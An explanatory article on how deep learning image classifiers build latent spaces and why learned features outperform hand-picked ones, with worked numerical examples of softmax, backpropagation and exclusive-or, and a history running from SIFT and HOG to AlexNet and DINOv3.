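# How deep learning classifiers build a latent space, and why it outgrows the features people can name

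## What a classifier computes and what its latent space is

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into "dog" and "cat", or emails into "spam" and "not spam". A deep learning classifier uses a neural network, which is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training on labelled examples sets these weights. The network turns an input into an answer by computing a series of lists of numbers, and it calculates its class scores from the last list. The numbers in that list are the coordinates of a point in the classifier's latent space, which has one axis for each number. "Latent" means hidden, because the numbers appear in neither the input nor the answer, and nobody decides beforehand what any of them should measure. Researchers have mostly measured latent spaces in image classifiers, whose inputs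 are also the easiest to picture.

### From pixels to the last representation

A computer stores a photograph as numbers. Quanta Magazine's illustrated introduction *How Can AI ID a Cat?* uses a greyscale picture in which each pixel is a number between 0 and 1. A grid of 50 by 50 pixels gives 2,500 numbers, so every picture of that size is one point in a space of 2,500 dimensions. Cat pictures fill some complicated region of this space. A real classifier such as ResNet-50, a 2016 network that is still a standard reference, takes 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers.

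The network processes these numbers in layers, each made up of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the total. According to the *Multilayer Perceptrons* chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, the most popular function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. The outputs of a layer's units form a new list of numbers, which is the input to the next layer.

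This list is the layer's representation of the picture. MIT's *Representation Learning*, a set of course notes, describes it as a point in a high-dimensional space, so each layer has its own latent space. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) tabulates how the list changes shape through ResNet-50. An early stage holds 256 numbers at each position of a 28 by 28 grid laid over the picture. Later stages hold 1,024 numbers per position on a 14 by 14 grid, and finally 2,048 per position on a 7 by 7 grid. The network thus keeps less detail about where things are and more measurements of what is there. Averaging over the 49 positions of the final grid leaves 2,048 numbers for the whole picture.

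Without the nonlinear function between them, any number of layers could compute only what a single layer can. If two layers compute only weighted sums, the first turns the input x into W₁x + b₁, and the second turns that into W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂. This equals (W₂W₁)x + (W₂b₁ + b₂), which is a single weighted sum with different weights. As Dive into Deep Learning explains, the nonlinear function keeps the layers from collapsing into one.

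### Scores, probabilities and loss

Write h for the last representation. The final layer, the linear readout, gives each class a score by taking a weighted sum of the entries of h and adding a bias:

z = Wh + b

Here W holds one row of weights for each class, and z is the list of scores. Suppose a toy network has only three latent dimensions and two classes. Its readout computes

dog score = 1.0h₁ − 1.0h₂ + 0.5h₃

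cat score = −0.5h₁ + 1.0h₂ + 1.0h₃ + 0.5

The classifier maps photo A, which shows a dog, to h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0). The photo's dog score is 2.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 = 2.0, and its cat score is −1.0 + 0.5 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 1.0.

Scores can be negative and need not add up to 1, so the network converts them into probabilities with the softmax function, which divides the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. For photo A the exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, their sum is 10.11, and the probabilities are 0.73 for dog and 0.27 for cat. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores because, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression* shows, the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the probabilities unchanged. A gap of 1.0 makes dog about 2.7 times as probable as cat.

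Training uses a measure of how wrong the network's output is, usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the true class. Photo A shows a dog, so its loss is −ln 0.73 = 0.31. Had it shown a cat, the loss would have been −ln 0.27 = 1.31. The loss approaches 0 as the probability of the true class approaches 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0, so a mistake made with high confidence has a much larger loss than one made with low confidence. For an ambiguous picture, the expected loss is lowest when the output probabilities match the true chances. If a blurry photo has a 60% chance of being a shirt and a 40% chance of being a T-shirt, the best output is 0.6 and 0.4. Training adjusts the weights of every layer, including the readout, to reduce the average loss over the labelled examples.

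Two more photos complete the toy example.

| Photo | True class | h | Dog score | Cat score | Probability of dog | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| B | cat | (0.5, 1.5, 1.0) | −0.5 | 2.75 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| C | dog | (4.0, 2.0, 1.0) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.31 |

### Why the earlier layers have to do the work

The toy network switches from "cat" to "dog" where the two scores are equal. Setting them equal gives 1.5h₁ − 2.0h₂ − 0.5h₃ = 0.5, the equation of a plane through the three-dimensional latent space. Photos A and C lie on one side of the plane and photo B lies on the other. The boundary would be flat whatever the weights were, because each score is a weighted sum of the coordinates. With more classes there are more planes, and each class gets a region with flat sides and no dents. The equivalent flat boundaries in a 2,048-dimensional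 space are called hyperplanes.

Classes are linearly separable if flat boundaries can divide them without error. "Dog" and "cat" are far from linearly separable in raw pixels, so the earlier layers must move the points until the classes are separable, or nearly so, for the readout to succeed.

A small example shows how a layer can do this. Suppose the input is a single number x, the brightness of the left half of a picture minus the brightness of the right half, and the task is to tell pictures with an edge down the middle from plain ones. Pictures with an edge have x = 1 or x = −1, depending on which half is brighter, and plain pictures have x = 0. No single threshold on x can separate 0 from both 1 and −1. Now add a layer with two ReLU units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x). The layer maps pictures with an edge to (1, 0) or (0, 1) and plain pictures to (0, 0), so the line h₁ + h₂ = 0.5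 separates them.

The layer in this example added no information about the picture, and no layer can. Alain and Bengio stress this by citing the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory which states that processing a signal can preserve or lose information about its source but never create any. Everything a network could use to recognise a lion is already in the pixels. The layers make that information easier to use for the weighted sum at the end, which can only do a very simple calculation. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference between holding information and making it usable by comparing a photograph of a lion with a page of hexadecimal code for the same scene. The code holds more information, but only the photograph would help a person recognise the lion in time to escape. They attribute the gain in usability to the loss, which directly pushes the last layer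 to become linearly separable, while any separability in earlier layers arises as a by-product.

A classifier can discard information that does not help it tell the classes apart, and by its last layers this can be a surprising amount of the picture, such as the exact pattern of leaves behind a dog. A generative model, a network that produces images, has to keep more detail, because it must be able to rebuild a picture from each point in its latent space.

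### Dimensions, directions, variables, clusters and concepts

A dimension is one coordinate of the latent space, the output of a single unit. Among the toy photos, photo A has the value 2.0 on the first dimension and photo C has 4.0. A direction is any weighted combination of dimensions along which a representation can be measured. For example, the combination 1.5h₁ − 2.0h₂ − 0.5h₃, whose value decides between dog and cat, is a direction. Photos A and C both measure 1.5 along it, and photo B measures −2.75. The classifier's probabilities depend only on this combination, so they are identical for photos A and C, even though the two photos differ by a factor of two on the first dimension and four on the second. Each class also has its own direction. CS231n's *Linear Classification Loss Visualization*, an interactive page from a Stanford course, shows the weights of each class as an arrow pointing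 the way its score increases.

A learned variable is a quantity that the network computes from the picture because training favoured it, and researchers usually measure it along a direction. If the value along the dog–cat direction rises with the length of the animal's muzzle across photos, the network has a learned variable that people can name. The value could instead follow a mixture of muzzle shape, ear angle and fur texture that no language has a word for. The arithmetic would look the same in both cases, and only a comparison with many pictures could tell them apart.

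A cluster is a group of representations that lie closer to one another than to the rest. If every photo of a husky landed near photo C, the huskies would form a cluster, even if the training labels were no more specific than "dog". Classes can be separable without forming clusters. The dog in photo A lies about 1.8 units from the cat in photo B and 2.5 units from the dog in photo C, yet the plane puts both dogs on the correct side. Whether real classifiers also gather each class into a tight group therefore has to be measured.

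A concept is a kind or property that groups inputs, such as "husky", "dog" or "striped", whether or not it was a label in training. In the latent space, a concept may correspond to a cluster or a direction, or it may have no simple counterpart.

A probe is a simple classifier, normally a linear one, that researchers fit to a trained network's frozen representation to test what can be read from it. Alain and Bengio, who named the probe, compare it to a thermometer because it takes measurements without changing the network. A probe can use different labels from those used to train the network, so researchers could test for "striped" in a network trained only with animal names as labels.

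A manifold is a smooth, possibly curved set of points that vary in only a few ways. For example, photographs of one dog slowly turning its head trace a curve through the 150,528 dimensions of pixel space, because only the angle of its head changes.

### Typical widths

The width of the latent space is the number of entries in h, which is 2,048 in ResNet-50. Many newer image networks are vision transformers, which cut the picture into small square patches and pass one list of numbers per patch through a stack of identical blocks. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, gives 196 lists. The representation of the whole picture is either the average of these lists or an additional list, called the class token, that the network processes alongside them. In both cases, the width of the latent space is the length of one list.

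Designers set this width before training, and it differs by about a factor of ten across commonly used networks. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) lists the dimensions of the original vision transformers (ViT) and the DINOv2 family. The figure for the largest DINOv3 model comes from the paper that introduced it, *DINOv3* (2025).

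| Network | Weights and biases | Width |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, smallest | 22 million | 384 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 768 |
| ViT-L | 307 million | 1,024 |
| ViT-H | 632 million | 1,280 |
| DINOv2, largest | 1.1 billion | 1,536 |
| DINOv3, largest | 6.7 billion | 4,096 |

Networks in the middle of this range are still in everyday use. *Growing to See* (2026), for example, used the DINOv3 recipe to train a ViT-L/16 network with 24 layers and a width of 1,024. The DINO networks learn from pictures without class labels. They become classifiers when someone fits a linear readout to the finished representation, as the DINOv3 team did with ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs. After a shortened training run, such a readout reached 87.2% accuracy.

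The last layer is the natural place to study how a classifier reaches its own decision, since the scores come directly from it, but it may be a poor choice for other tasks. Odonnat and colleagues fitted probes at many points inside 15 vision networks, for 18 image datasets. In 64.8% of the 270 pairings of network and dataset, the best place to probe was inside a block, directly after the nonlinearity. For ViT-L, the best place beat the final output by 4.4 percentage points on average, which is an upper limit because the researchers picked the best place by its test accuracy. In the ViT networks, the list after the nonlinearity is also four times as long as the block's output, which may account for some of its lead.

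## Why colour, roundness and other hand-picked features do not separate the classes

A person could choose the axes instead of letting training find thousands of unnamed coordinates. To classify fruit, for example, a program might measure how red and how round each object is, plot it as a point and draw boundaries between the kinds. Redness and roundness are hand-picked features, which are properties that someone chooses and defines before training. The leading image classifiers relied on hand-picked features until 2012, although these had long been more complex than redness.

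### Apples, tomatoes, oranges and red balls

Suppose a classifier must sort photographs of apples, tomatoes, oranges and red rubber balls. Colour is the object's average hue, on a scale where 0 is red, 0.25 is orange, 0.5 is yellow and 1 is green. Roundness is 4π times the area inside the object's outline, divided by the square of the outline's length. A circle scores 1 and a square scores 0.79. The ranges in this table are made up but plausible.

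| Object | Colour | Roundness |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.00 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 0.98 |
| Tomato | 0.00 to 0.20 | 0.94 to 1.00 |
| Orange | 0.18 to 0.35 | 0.97 to 1.00 |
| Red ball | 0.00 to 0.05 | 0.99 to 1.00 |

The classes overlap in colour and roundness. An object with colour 0.03 and roundness 0.96 may be an apple or a tomato, and one with colour 0.03 and roundness 0.995 may be a tomato or a ball. Even a more flexible boundary cannot separate objects with identical measurements. If 60% of the objects with the second pair of measurements are tomatoes and 40% are balls, the best possible rule labels them all "tomato" and is wrong 40% of the time. The photograph may show a green stalk that identifies the tomato, but the two measurements do not record the stalk, so no later calculation can recover it from them.

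Two axes also allow very few distinctions. Cherries, pomegranates, cricket balls and Christmas baubles would all fall in the same corner as tomatoes and red balls.

The class a feature points to can depend on the value of another feature. Suppose a classifier must separate fruit (lumpy red apples and round oranges) from toys (round red balls and square orange bricks). Greater roundness makes a toy more likely among red objects, but a fruit more likely among orange ones. A weighted sum gives roundness a single fixed weight, so greater roundness has to favour the same class whatever the colour, and no choice of weights classifies all four kinds of object correctly. Logicians call this pattern exclusive-or, and a network with one hidden layer can solve it.

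Finally, someone has to write a program that computes roundness from pixels, and the result changes with how the object is photographed. If the straight edge of a box hides half of a ball, the visible half-disc has a roundness of 0.75, lower than a square's. A tomato three-quarters as tall as it is wide scores 1.00 from above and 0.97 from the side. If the shaded side of an apple is as dark as the background, the program may trace only the lit part.

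Colour is no easier to measure, because the value at a pixel depends on the light as well as the surface. Suppose orange peel reflects 90% of red light, 50% of green and 10% of blue. In white light its colour on the scale above is 0.25. Late-afternoon light might contain only 60% as much green as red, and 40% as much blue. The camera would then record red, green and blue in the proportions 0.90, 0.30 and 0.04, which gives a colour of 0.15, in the range for tomatoes. To correct for this, the program would need to know the colour of the light, just as it would need to know which parts of an object are hidden to measure its roundness. Measuring a simple property reliably therefore requires some understanding of the whole scene.

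### How many classes a few features can separate

When features take a fixed set of values, counting the possible combinations gives an exact limit on accuracy. Suppose someone describes every object with one of 11 colour names and one of 5 shapes, which allows 11 × 5 = 55 descriptions. A rule that receives only the description must give the same answer for every object that shares it, so the rule can name at most 55 classes. If there are 1,000 equally common classes, each class makes up 0.1% of the objects, and the rule's accuracy is at most 55 × 0.1% = 5.5%.

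This limit applies even if nobody ever misjudges a colour or a shape. It is also generous, because reaching it would require 55 classes to each have a cell that contains all of their members. Apples do not fit in one cell because they can be red, yellow or green.

Each added feature multiplies the number of cells. Three sizes would raise it to 165 and the limit to 16.5%, and adding four textures would raise it to 660 and the limit to 66%. Classifiers built on named attributes therefore use dozens or hundreds of them.

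The counting bound does not apply to continuous measurements, since a number between 0 and 1 can take any number of values. They still contain noise, from both measurement error and real differences between members of a class. If 1,024 classes sat on a perfect 32 by 32 grid of colour and roundness, with each axis running from 0 to 1, neighbouring classes would be about 0.032 apart. Picking the nearest grid point would give the right class about 80% of the time if the members of each class were scattered around their grid point in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 on each axis. With a standard deviation of 0.1, accuracy would drop to about 2%. Real classes are much closer to the second case, and they are not arranged on a grid.

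### Adding up many weak cues

Features that separate two classes poorly on their own can separate them well together. Take a single cue, such as glossiness, that follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in each of two equally common classes. The two curves have the same width and different means. Write d′ for the gap between the means, measured in standard deviations. The best boundary lies halfway between the means, so it is d′/2 standard deviations from each, and

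accuracy = Φ(d′/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its mean. If glossiness separates apples from tomatoes with d′ = 0.5, the accuracy is Φ(0.25), or about 60%. Guessing would give 50%.

Adding up 100 cues of this strength, each with a standard deviation of 1, gives a sum whose class means differ by 100 × 0.5 = 50. If the cues vary independently within each class, their random variations partly cancel, and the standard deviation of the sum is only √100 = 10. This gives d′ = 50/10 = 5 and an accuracy of Φ(2.5), or about 99%.

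Real cues seldom vary independently. Dim light, for example, changes every colour measurement in a photograph at once. If every pair of cues has a correlation of ρ within each class, the sum of n cues has a variance of n + n(n − 1)ρ, so that

d′ = 0.5n / √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

With 100 cues and a correlation of only 0.1, the variance is 1,090 and the standard deviation is 33.0. As a result, d′ falls from 5 to 1.51 and accuracy from about 99% to about 78%.

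| Number of cues | Accuracy if independent | Accuracy with correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 79% | 72% |
| 100 | 99% | 78% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 78% |

Increasing the number of correlated cues from 100 to 1,000 raises accuracy by less than one percentage point. However many cues there are, d′ stays below 0.5/√0.1 = 1.58, the value that ten independent cues would give.

Added cues must therefore carry information that the existing ones lack. A cue can do this even if it does not separate the classes at all by itself. For example, the colour of the wall behind a bowl of fruit is the same on average for apples and tomatoes, but it indicates the colour of the light, so a classifier can use it to correct the colour of the fruit.

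This makes it hard even for a diligent person to pick features by hand. Someone asked to tell apples from tomatoes might suggest colour, size, gloss and the shape of the stalk. Many further suggestions would overlap with earlier ones, and nobody could judge by eye how much information each new cue added or how much weight to give it.

### The descriptors that engineers designed

Computer vision researchers responded by measuring thousands of small patches instead of a few properties of the whole object. They called the list of numbers that summarises a patch a descriptor. *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints* (Lowe, 2004) fully describes how to compute one of the best-known descriptors, the scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT).

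SIFT begins by choosing which patches to describe. The program blurs the picture by different amounts and subtracts each blurred version from the next. It keeps the points where the difference is larger, or smaller, than at all 26 neighbouring points in position and degree of blur. After the program discards unstable points, a picture of 500 by 500 pixels typically has about 2,000 left, called keypoints. They tend to reappear on the same parts of an object when it is larger or smaller in the frame.

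Around each keypoint, the program measures the gradient, which is the direction and strength of the change in brightness from pixel to pixel. It records directions relative to the most common one, so that rotating the picture does not change the description. It then divides a grid of 16 by 16 gradient samples into blocks of 4 by 4 and adds up the gradient strength in each of eight directions within each block, which gives 128 numbers across the 16 blocks.

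The recipe handles several changes that spoil a simple measurement of roundness or colour. Adding the same brightness to every pixel does not change the differences between pixels. Higher contrast multiplies all 128 numbers by the same factor, which the program removes by scaling the list to a length of 1. An edge can also shift by a few samples and still count towards the same block.

Lowe chose the number of blocks and directions by experiment. A single block per patch did very badly at finding the right match in a database of 40,000 keypoints. Results improved up to 4 by 4 blocks with eight directions, but finer divisions could make them worse because the descriptor became more sensitive to distortion. A typical picture produces about 256,000 descriptor values, slightly more than its 250,000 pixels, so the gain over raw pixels is in stability rather than size.

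This stability has limits. When a flat surface turned by 50 degrees, just over half of its keypoints still matched correctly, and Lowe notes that solid objects tolerate considerably less rotation. He recommends taking training pictures at least every 30 degrees. His program recognises an object when at least three keypoints are consistent with the same object in the same position and orientation, even in clutter and with part of the object hidden. This method can find a particular object again, such as a toy already photographed from several sides. Recognising toys in general requires some account of what different toys have in common, which matching does not supply.

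*Histograms of Oriented Gradients for Human Detection* (2005) used similar measurements to find people in photographs. The method, HOG, divides the picture into a grid and records how strong the edges are in each direction within each square. In experiments, it worked best when it distinguished directions finely and positions rather coarsely, and adjusted carefully for local contrast. The result is a rough map of the edges, in which a standing person makes a recognisable pattern. HOG distinguished pictures with people from those without almost perfectly on an existing collection of pedestrian photographs from MIT, so its designers assembled a harder collection, with more than 1,800 annotated images of people in varied poses.

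### The 2012 ImageNet contest

ImageNet's annual contest was a much broader test, with 1,000 classes and about 1.2 million labelled training pictures. A program could give five answers for each test picture, and its top-5 error was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. Under this rule, the 55-cell classifier described earlier could name five classes per cell, or at most 275 of the 1,000, so its error would be at least 72.5%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' history of the contest, reports that three of the eleven teams in the first contest, in 2010, had higher errors.

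The 2010 winner, a team from NEC, reached 28.2% using SIFT and another hand-designed descriptor. Many of the other strong entries in these years used Fisher vectors, which summarise how the descriptors in one picture differ from a statistical model of descriptors in general. A linear classifier then predicted the class from this summary. Training already set the classifier's weights in these systems, but people had designed the measurements it used.

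In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto entered the ImageNet competition with a deep network, now called AlexNet, whose input was the red, green and blue values of the pixels. The network learned all of its roughly 60 million weights and biases during training. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the team's original paper, reports a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers trained on Fisher vectors.

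The famous 15.3% error rate slightly overstates the network's accuracy, because it comes from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on the whole ImageNet collection of some 15 million pictures. Five networks that used only the contest's own data had an error rate of 16.4%, and a single network had 18.2%. The advantage over engineered features was therefore about 8 to 10 percentage points with the same training data. It also held on the 2010 pictures, where Krizhevsky and colleagues measured 17.0% against 25.7% for the best published system, which was based on SIFT and Fisher vectors.

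By the next year the vast majority of entrants had switched to deep networks. ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013* includes one exception, a team that extended a traditional system and reached 22.4%.

| Year | An entry with engineered features | Best deep network, contest data only |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | none |
| 2011 | 25.8% | none |
| 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 22.4% | 11.7% |

The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) reports that the error of the winning deep networks continued to fall, to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017. A trained person's error on the same task is about 5%. The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017 because little room for improvement remained.

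Researchers now mostly use a stricter measure, the share of pictures for which the first answer is correct. A single AlexNet scored about 59% on it, and the linear readout fitted to DINOv3, described earlier, scored 87.2%.

### Features that nobody chose, learned without labels

AlexNet differed from its rivals in many ways at once, including its depth and its use of labels to shape the features. A year earlier, Coates, Lee and Ng (2011) had isolated the effect of learning the features. In *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, they used only one layer of features and learned it without labels.

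They cut random 6-by-6-pixel patches from unlabelled pictures, evened out the patches' brightness and contrast, and transformed the pixel values to remove the correlations between them (whitening). K-means, an old and simple algorithm, then sorted the patches into K groups of similar patches and recorded each group's average. Many of these averages looked like short edges at various angles, although nothing in the method specified edges.

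Each average became one feature. If a new patch was further from that average than its mean distance to all the averages, the feature's value was 0. Otherwise, the closer the patch was to the average, the higher the value. The program computed these values for every patch position, added them up within each quarter of the picture, and passed the totals to a linear classifier. It used labels only in this last step.

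The main test was CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes.

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 37.3% |
| 1,600 features, each patch counted only towards its nearest average | 68.6% |
| 1,600 features, graded by closeness | 77.9% |
| 4,000 features, graded by closeness | 79.6% |

The best result beat everything published on CIFAR-10 at the time, including networks with two or three layers. Accuracy generally rose with the number of features for all the learning methods tested. Measuring 4,000 features in each quarter of a small picture turns it into a list of 16,000 numbers. Coates and colleagues explain that a very large number of nonlinear measurements can bring the classes closer to being linearly separable.

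Raw pixels are a weak baseline, and the experiment used only ten classes, far fewer than 1,000. Still, it shows that useful features can come from the statistics of pictures alone, without a designer or labels selecting them. It also gives the weak-cue calculation some practical support, because the gains came from large numbers of features and whitening made a crucial difference to K-means. But the final step needed plenty of labelled pictures. On another collection, STL-10, with only 100 labelled pictures per class, accuracy was 51.5%, compared with 31.8% for raw pixels.

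### Would better hand-picked features have been enough?

Engineers might have stopped working on hand-picked features too early. Their features were improving, as the drop to 22.4% in 2013 suggests, and the contest could only test descriptors that already existed. The comparison with AlexNet also involved more than features. Krizhevsky and colleagues trained their network on shifted and mirrored copies of the pictures, which enlarged the training set by a factor of 2,048, and say that without these copies they would have had to use a much smaller network.

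In principle, hand-written features could separate the classes as well as a trained network does, because the network is a formula and would be just as accurate if a person had written it. Engineers had already found part of that formula. Krizhevsky and colleagues found that the first layer of AlexNet had learned filters for blobs of colour and for edges and stripes of particular directions and widths, and the hand-designed features SIFT and HOG also measure edge directions. But people had not found a good way to combine such measurements to separate 1,000 classes.

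Hand-picked features often worked on narrow tasks. SIFT could find a known object in a cluttered scene, and HOG could distinguish pedestrians from the rest of the street. Their designers knew in advance which distinction mattered and could test each choice against it. A thousand classes form 499,500 pairs, and a measurement that separates people from lamp posts may be useless for separating two breeds of terrier. Krizhevsky and colleagues argue that careful hand-engineering scales less well than a general learning procedure with enough data and computation, especially when a task depends on combining many noisy cues. The contest results fit this argument but don't prove that designers could never have caught up.

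People still decided what kind of measurements AlexNet could make, while training determined the specific ones. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the picture. This design assumes that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern useful in one place will be useful in another. Krizhevsky and colleagues regard such assumptions as necessary because even ImageNet is too small to specify the whole task by example.

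## How training finds variables that separate the classes

Training repeatedly changes every weight in a classifier slightly, in whichever direction lowers the loss. This is easy to picture for the readout, because its weights act directly on the class scores. Hidden units, which lie between the input and the readout, have no labels specifying what they should output for a given photo. The backpropagation algorithm uses the errors at the output to calculate how each hidden unit should change. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the algorithm and used it to show that hidden units can come to represent useful features that nobody built in.

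### One update, with numbers

The toy network described earlier maps photo A, which shows a dog, to h = (2.0, 0.5, 1.0) and gives "dog" a probability of 0.73. The labels are 1 for dog and 0 for cat. The error for each class is its label minus its predicted probability, so it is +0.27 for dog and −0.27 for cat. With softmax and cross-entropy, each error equals the rate at which the loss falls as that class's score rises.

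To find out whether h₁ should rise or fall, the algorithm multiplies each error by the readout weight that connects h₁ to that class, and adds the results:

signal for h₁ = (1.0 × 0.27) + (−0.5 × −0.27) = 0.40

The signal is positive, so raising h₁ would lower the loss. The same sum gives −0.54 for h₂ and −0.13 for h₃, so lowering either of them would also lower the loss.

The unit itself computes h₁ = ReLU(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + c), where x₁ and x₂ are outputs of the layer before. A real unit would have hundreds of inputs or more. Suppose x = (3.0, 1.0), both weights are 0.5 and the bias c is 0, which gives the total of 2.0. The slope of a ReLU is 1 when its total is positive and 0 when it is negative. Each weight then changes by

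Δvᵢ = η × signal × slope × xᵢ

where η, the learning rate, is a small number that the designer chooses. With η = 0.1, v₁ rises by 0.1 × 0.40 × 1 × 3.0 = 0.12. The weight v₂ and the bias, whose input is always 1, each rise by 0.04. If nothing else changes, photo A now gives h₁ = 2.44. The gap between the dog and cat scores widens from 1.0 to 1.67, the probability of dog rises to 0.84 and the loss falls from 0.31 to 0.17.

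Earlier layers repeat the calculation. Each unit multiplies its signal by its slope, and the layer before it uses the product as its error. Hinton (1986), in *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, notes that this backward pass takes about as much computation as the forward pass, however many weights there are.

The size of an update depends on how wrong the network is. Photo B shows a cat, and the network already gives "cat" a probability of 0.96, so the signal for h₁ is about seven times weaker than for photo A. Training also averages the updates over many photos. A weight grows steadily only if its input tends to be large when the signal is positive and small when the signal is negative. An input unrelated to the remaining errors raises its weight on some photos and lowers it on others, and these changes roughly cancel.

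### Nothing in the update refers to meaning

The formula for Δvᵢ contains the errors, the readout weights, the slope and the inputs, none of which depends on whether a person could describe what the unit measures. If muzzle length, a mixture of ear angle and fur texture that has no name, and a cue that people never use all produced the same numbers on every training photo, they would receive identical updates.

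People influence the outcome indirectly by choosing the labels, the photographs and the architecture. Designers also often add a term to the loss that keeps the weights small. This term favours some variables over others, but it depends only on the size of the weights, not on whether people can name the variables.

Hinton proposed describing a hidden unit by the set of inputs that activate it, which avoids the question of whether the network really understands a feature such as "old". Each unit divides all inputs into two groups, and in a good set of units, these divisions make the regularities of the task easy to express. Some useful divisions match a word, but whether they do has no effect on the training update.

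### Exclusive-or as a worked case

Exclusive-or, the pattern behind the red and orange toys in the previous section, is the smallest problem that requires a network to build a new variable. It has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when they differ.

As with the toys, no weighted sum of the inputs can separate the two classes. Two hidden units are enough to remove the difficulty. They are the pair from the earlier edge example, applied to x₁ − x₂:

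| x₁ | x₂ | Label | h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | h₁ + h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The sum h₁ + h₂ shows whether the inputs differ, and a threshold of 0.5 on it separates the classes. Knowing only x₁ or only x₂ leaves the two classes equally likely.

The training update can find those two units without a person writing them down. As an example, one hidden unit computes ReLU(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂), with no bias. Its weights start at v = (0.3, −0.1), and its readout weight towards "differ" is +1. Early in training, the network's probabilities are close to 0.5, so every error is roughly 0.5 in size. For simplicity, the arithmetic below uses 0.5 throughout, with a learning rate of 0.2.

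The input (1, 0) turns the unit on and has label 1, so training on it raises v₁ by 0.1. The input (1, 1) also turns the unit on but has label 0, so training on it lowers both weights by 0.1. The other two inputs leave the unit off and change nothing. One sweep through the four cases therefore leaves v₁ unchanged and lowers v₂ by 0.1. After two sweeps the weights are (0.3, −0.3), and (1, 1) no longer turns the unit on. On the next sweep only (1, 0) has any effect, and v₁ rises to 0.4. That turns the unit back on for (1, 1), so the following sweep lowers v₂ to −0.4. The weights continue to grow in small alternating steps along the direction (1, −1), which makes the unit a multiple of ReLU(x₁ − x₂). A second unit that starts at (−0.1, 0.3) grows into ReLU(x₂ − x₁) in the same way.

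Some starting weights don't work. With v = (0.3, 0.1), three of the inputs turn the unit on, but their contributions to the update cancel exactly, so the weights don't change. With two negative weights, the unit is off for every input, so its slope is always 0 and it never changes. If both units started with identical weights, they would receive identical updates and could learn only one half of the solution. Rumelhart and colleagues started with small random weights to prevent this. They also reported that networks very rarely got stuck at a poor solution, and that they had seen this only in networks with just enough connections for the task. Adding a few more connections opened routes around these poor solutions.

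Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network on a larger problem related to exclusive-or. It had to detect whether a row of six input units, each on or off, was symmetrical about its centre. After 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible rows, the network solved the problem with two hidden units. In each hidden unit, the weights at mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetrical row gave a total of zero. The weights on each side were in the ratio 1:2:4, which gives each of the eight possible half-rows a different sum, so only its mirror image can cancel it. The second hidden unit had the same weights with the signs reversed, just as ReLU(x₂ − x₁) reverses ReLU(x₁ − x₂), so an asymmetrical row always turned on one of the two.

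### The family-tree network

Exclusive-or has one natural solution, which a person can check by hand. Hinton and his colleagues also tried a more structured task, in which the hidden units could have learned many different things. They drew an English and an Italian family tree, each with twelve people and the same shape. The trees contain 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt Jennifer", built from twelve relationships such as father, niece and husband. The network received the first person and the relationship, and had to turn on the output unit for each person who completed the fact.

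Each of the 24 people had their own input unit, so the inputs contained no information about which people were similar. These 24 units fed into a layer of only six units, which had to represent each person as six numbers.

After 1,500 sweeps through 100 of the facts, the researchers inspected the weights into those six units. One unit mainly separated the English from the Italians. Another encoded generation, with an intermediate value for the middle generation, and a third encoded a person's branch of the family. Hinton emphasises that nobody had told the network that generation was a useful feature or that it had three values.

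These variables lower the error by narrowing the possible answers. Everyone in these trees has the same nationality as their relatives, so one unit that encodes nationality can rule out half of the possible answers. A person's generation and the relationship "has-father" together determine the generation of the answer. Most of the units ignored nationality and gave an English person nearly the same pattern as the Italian in the matching position, so what the network learned about one family also applied to the other.

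None of the six units encoded whether the first person was male or female, although a human designer would probably pick that as one of the first features. Every relationship in the set already determines the sex of the answer (an aunt is always a woman), so the first person's sex gave no further help. Hinton expected that adding a relationship such as "spouse" would have pushed the network to encode it.

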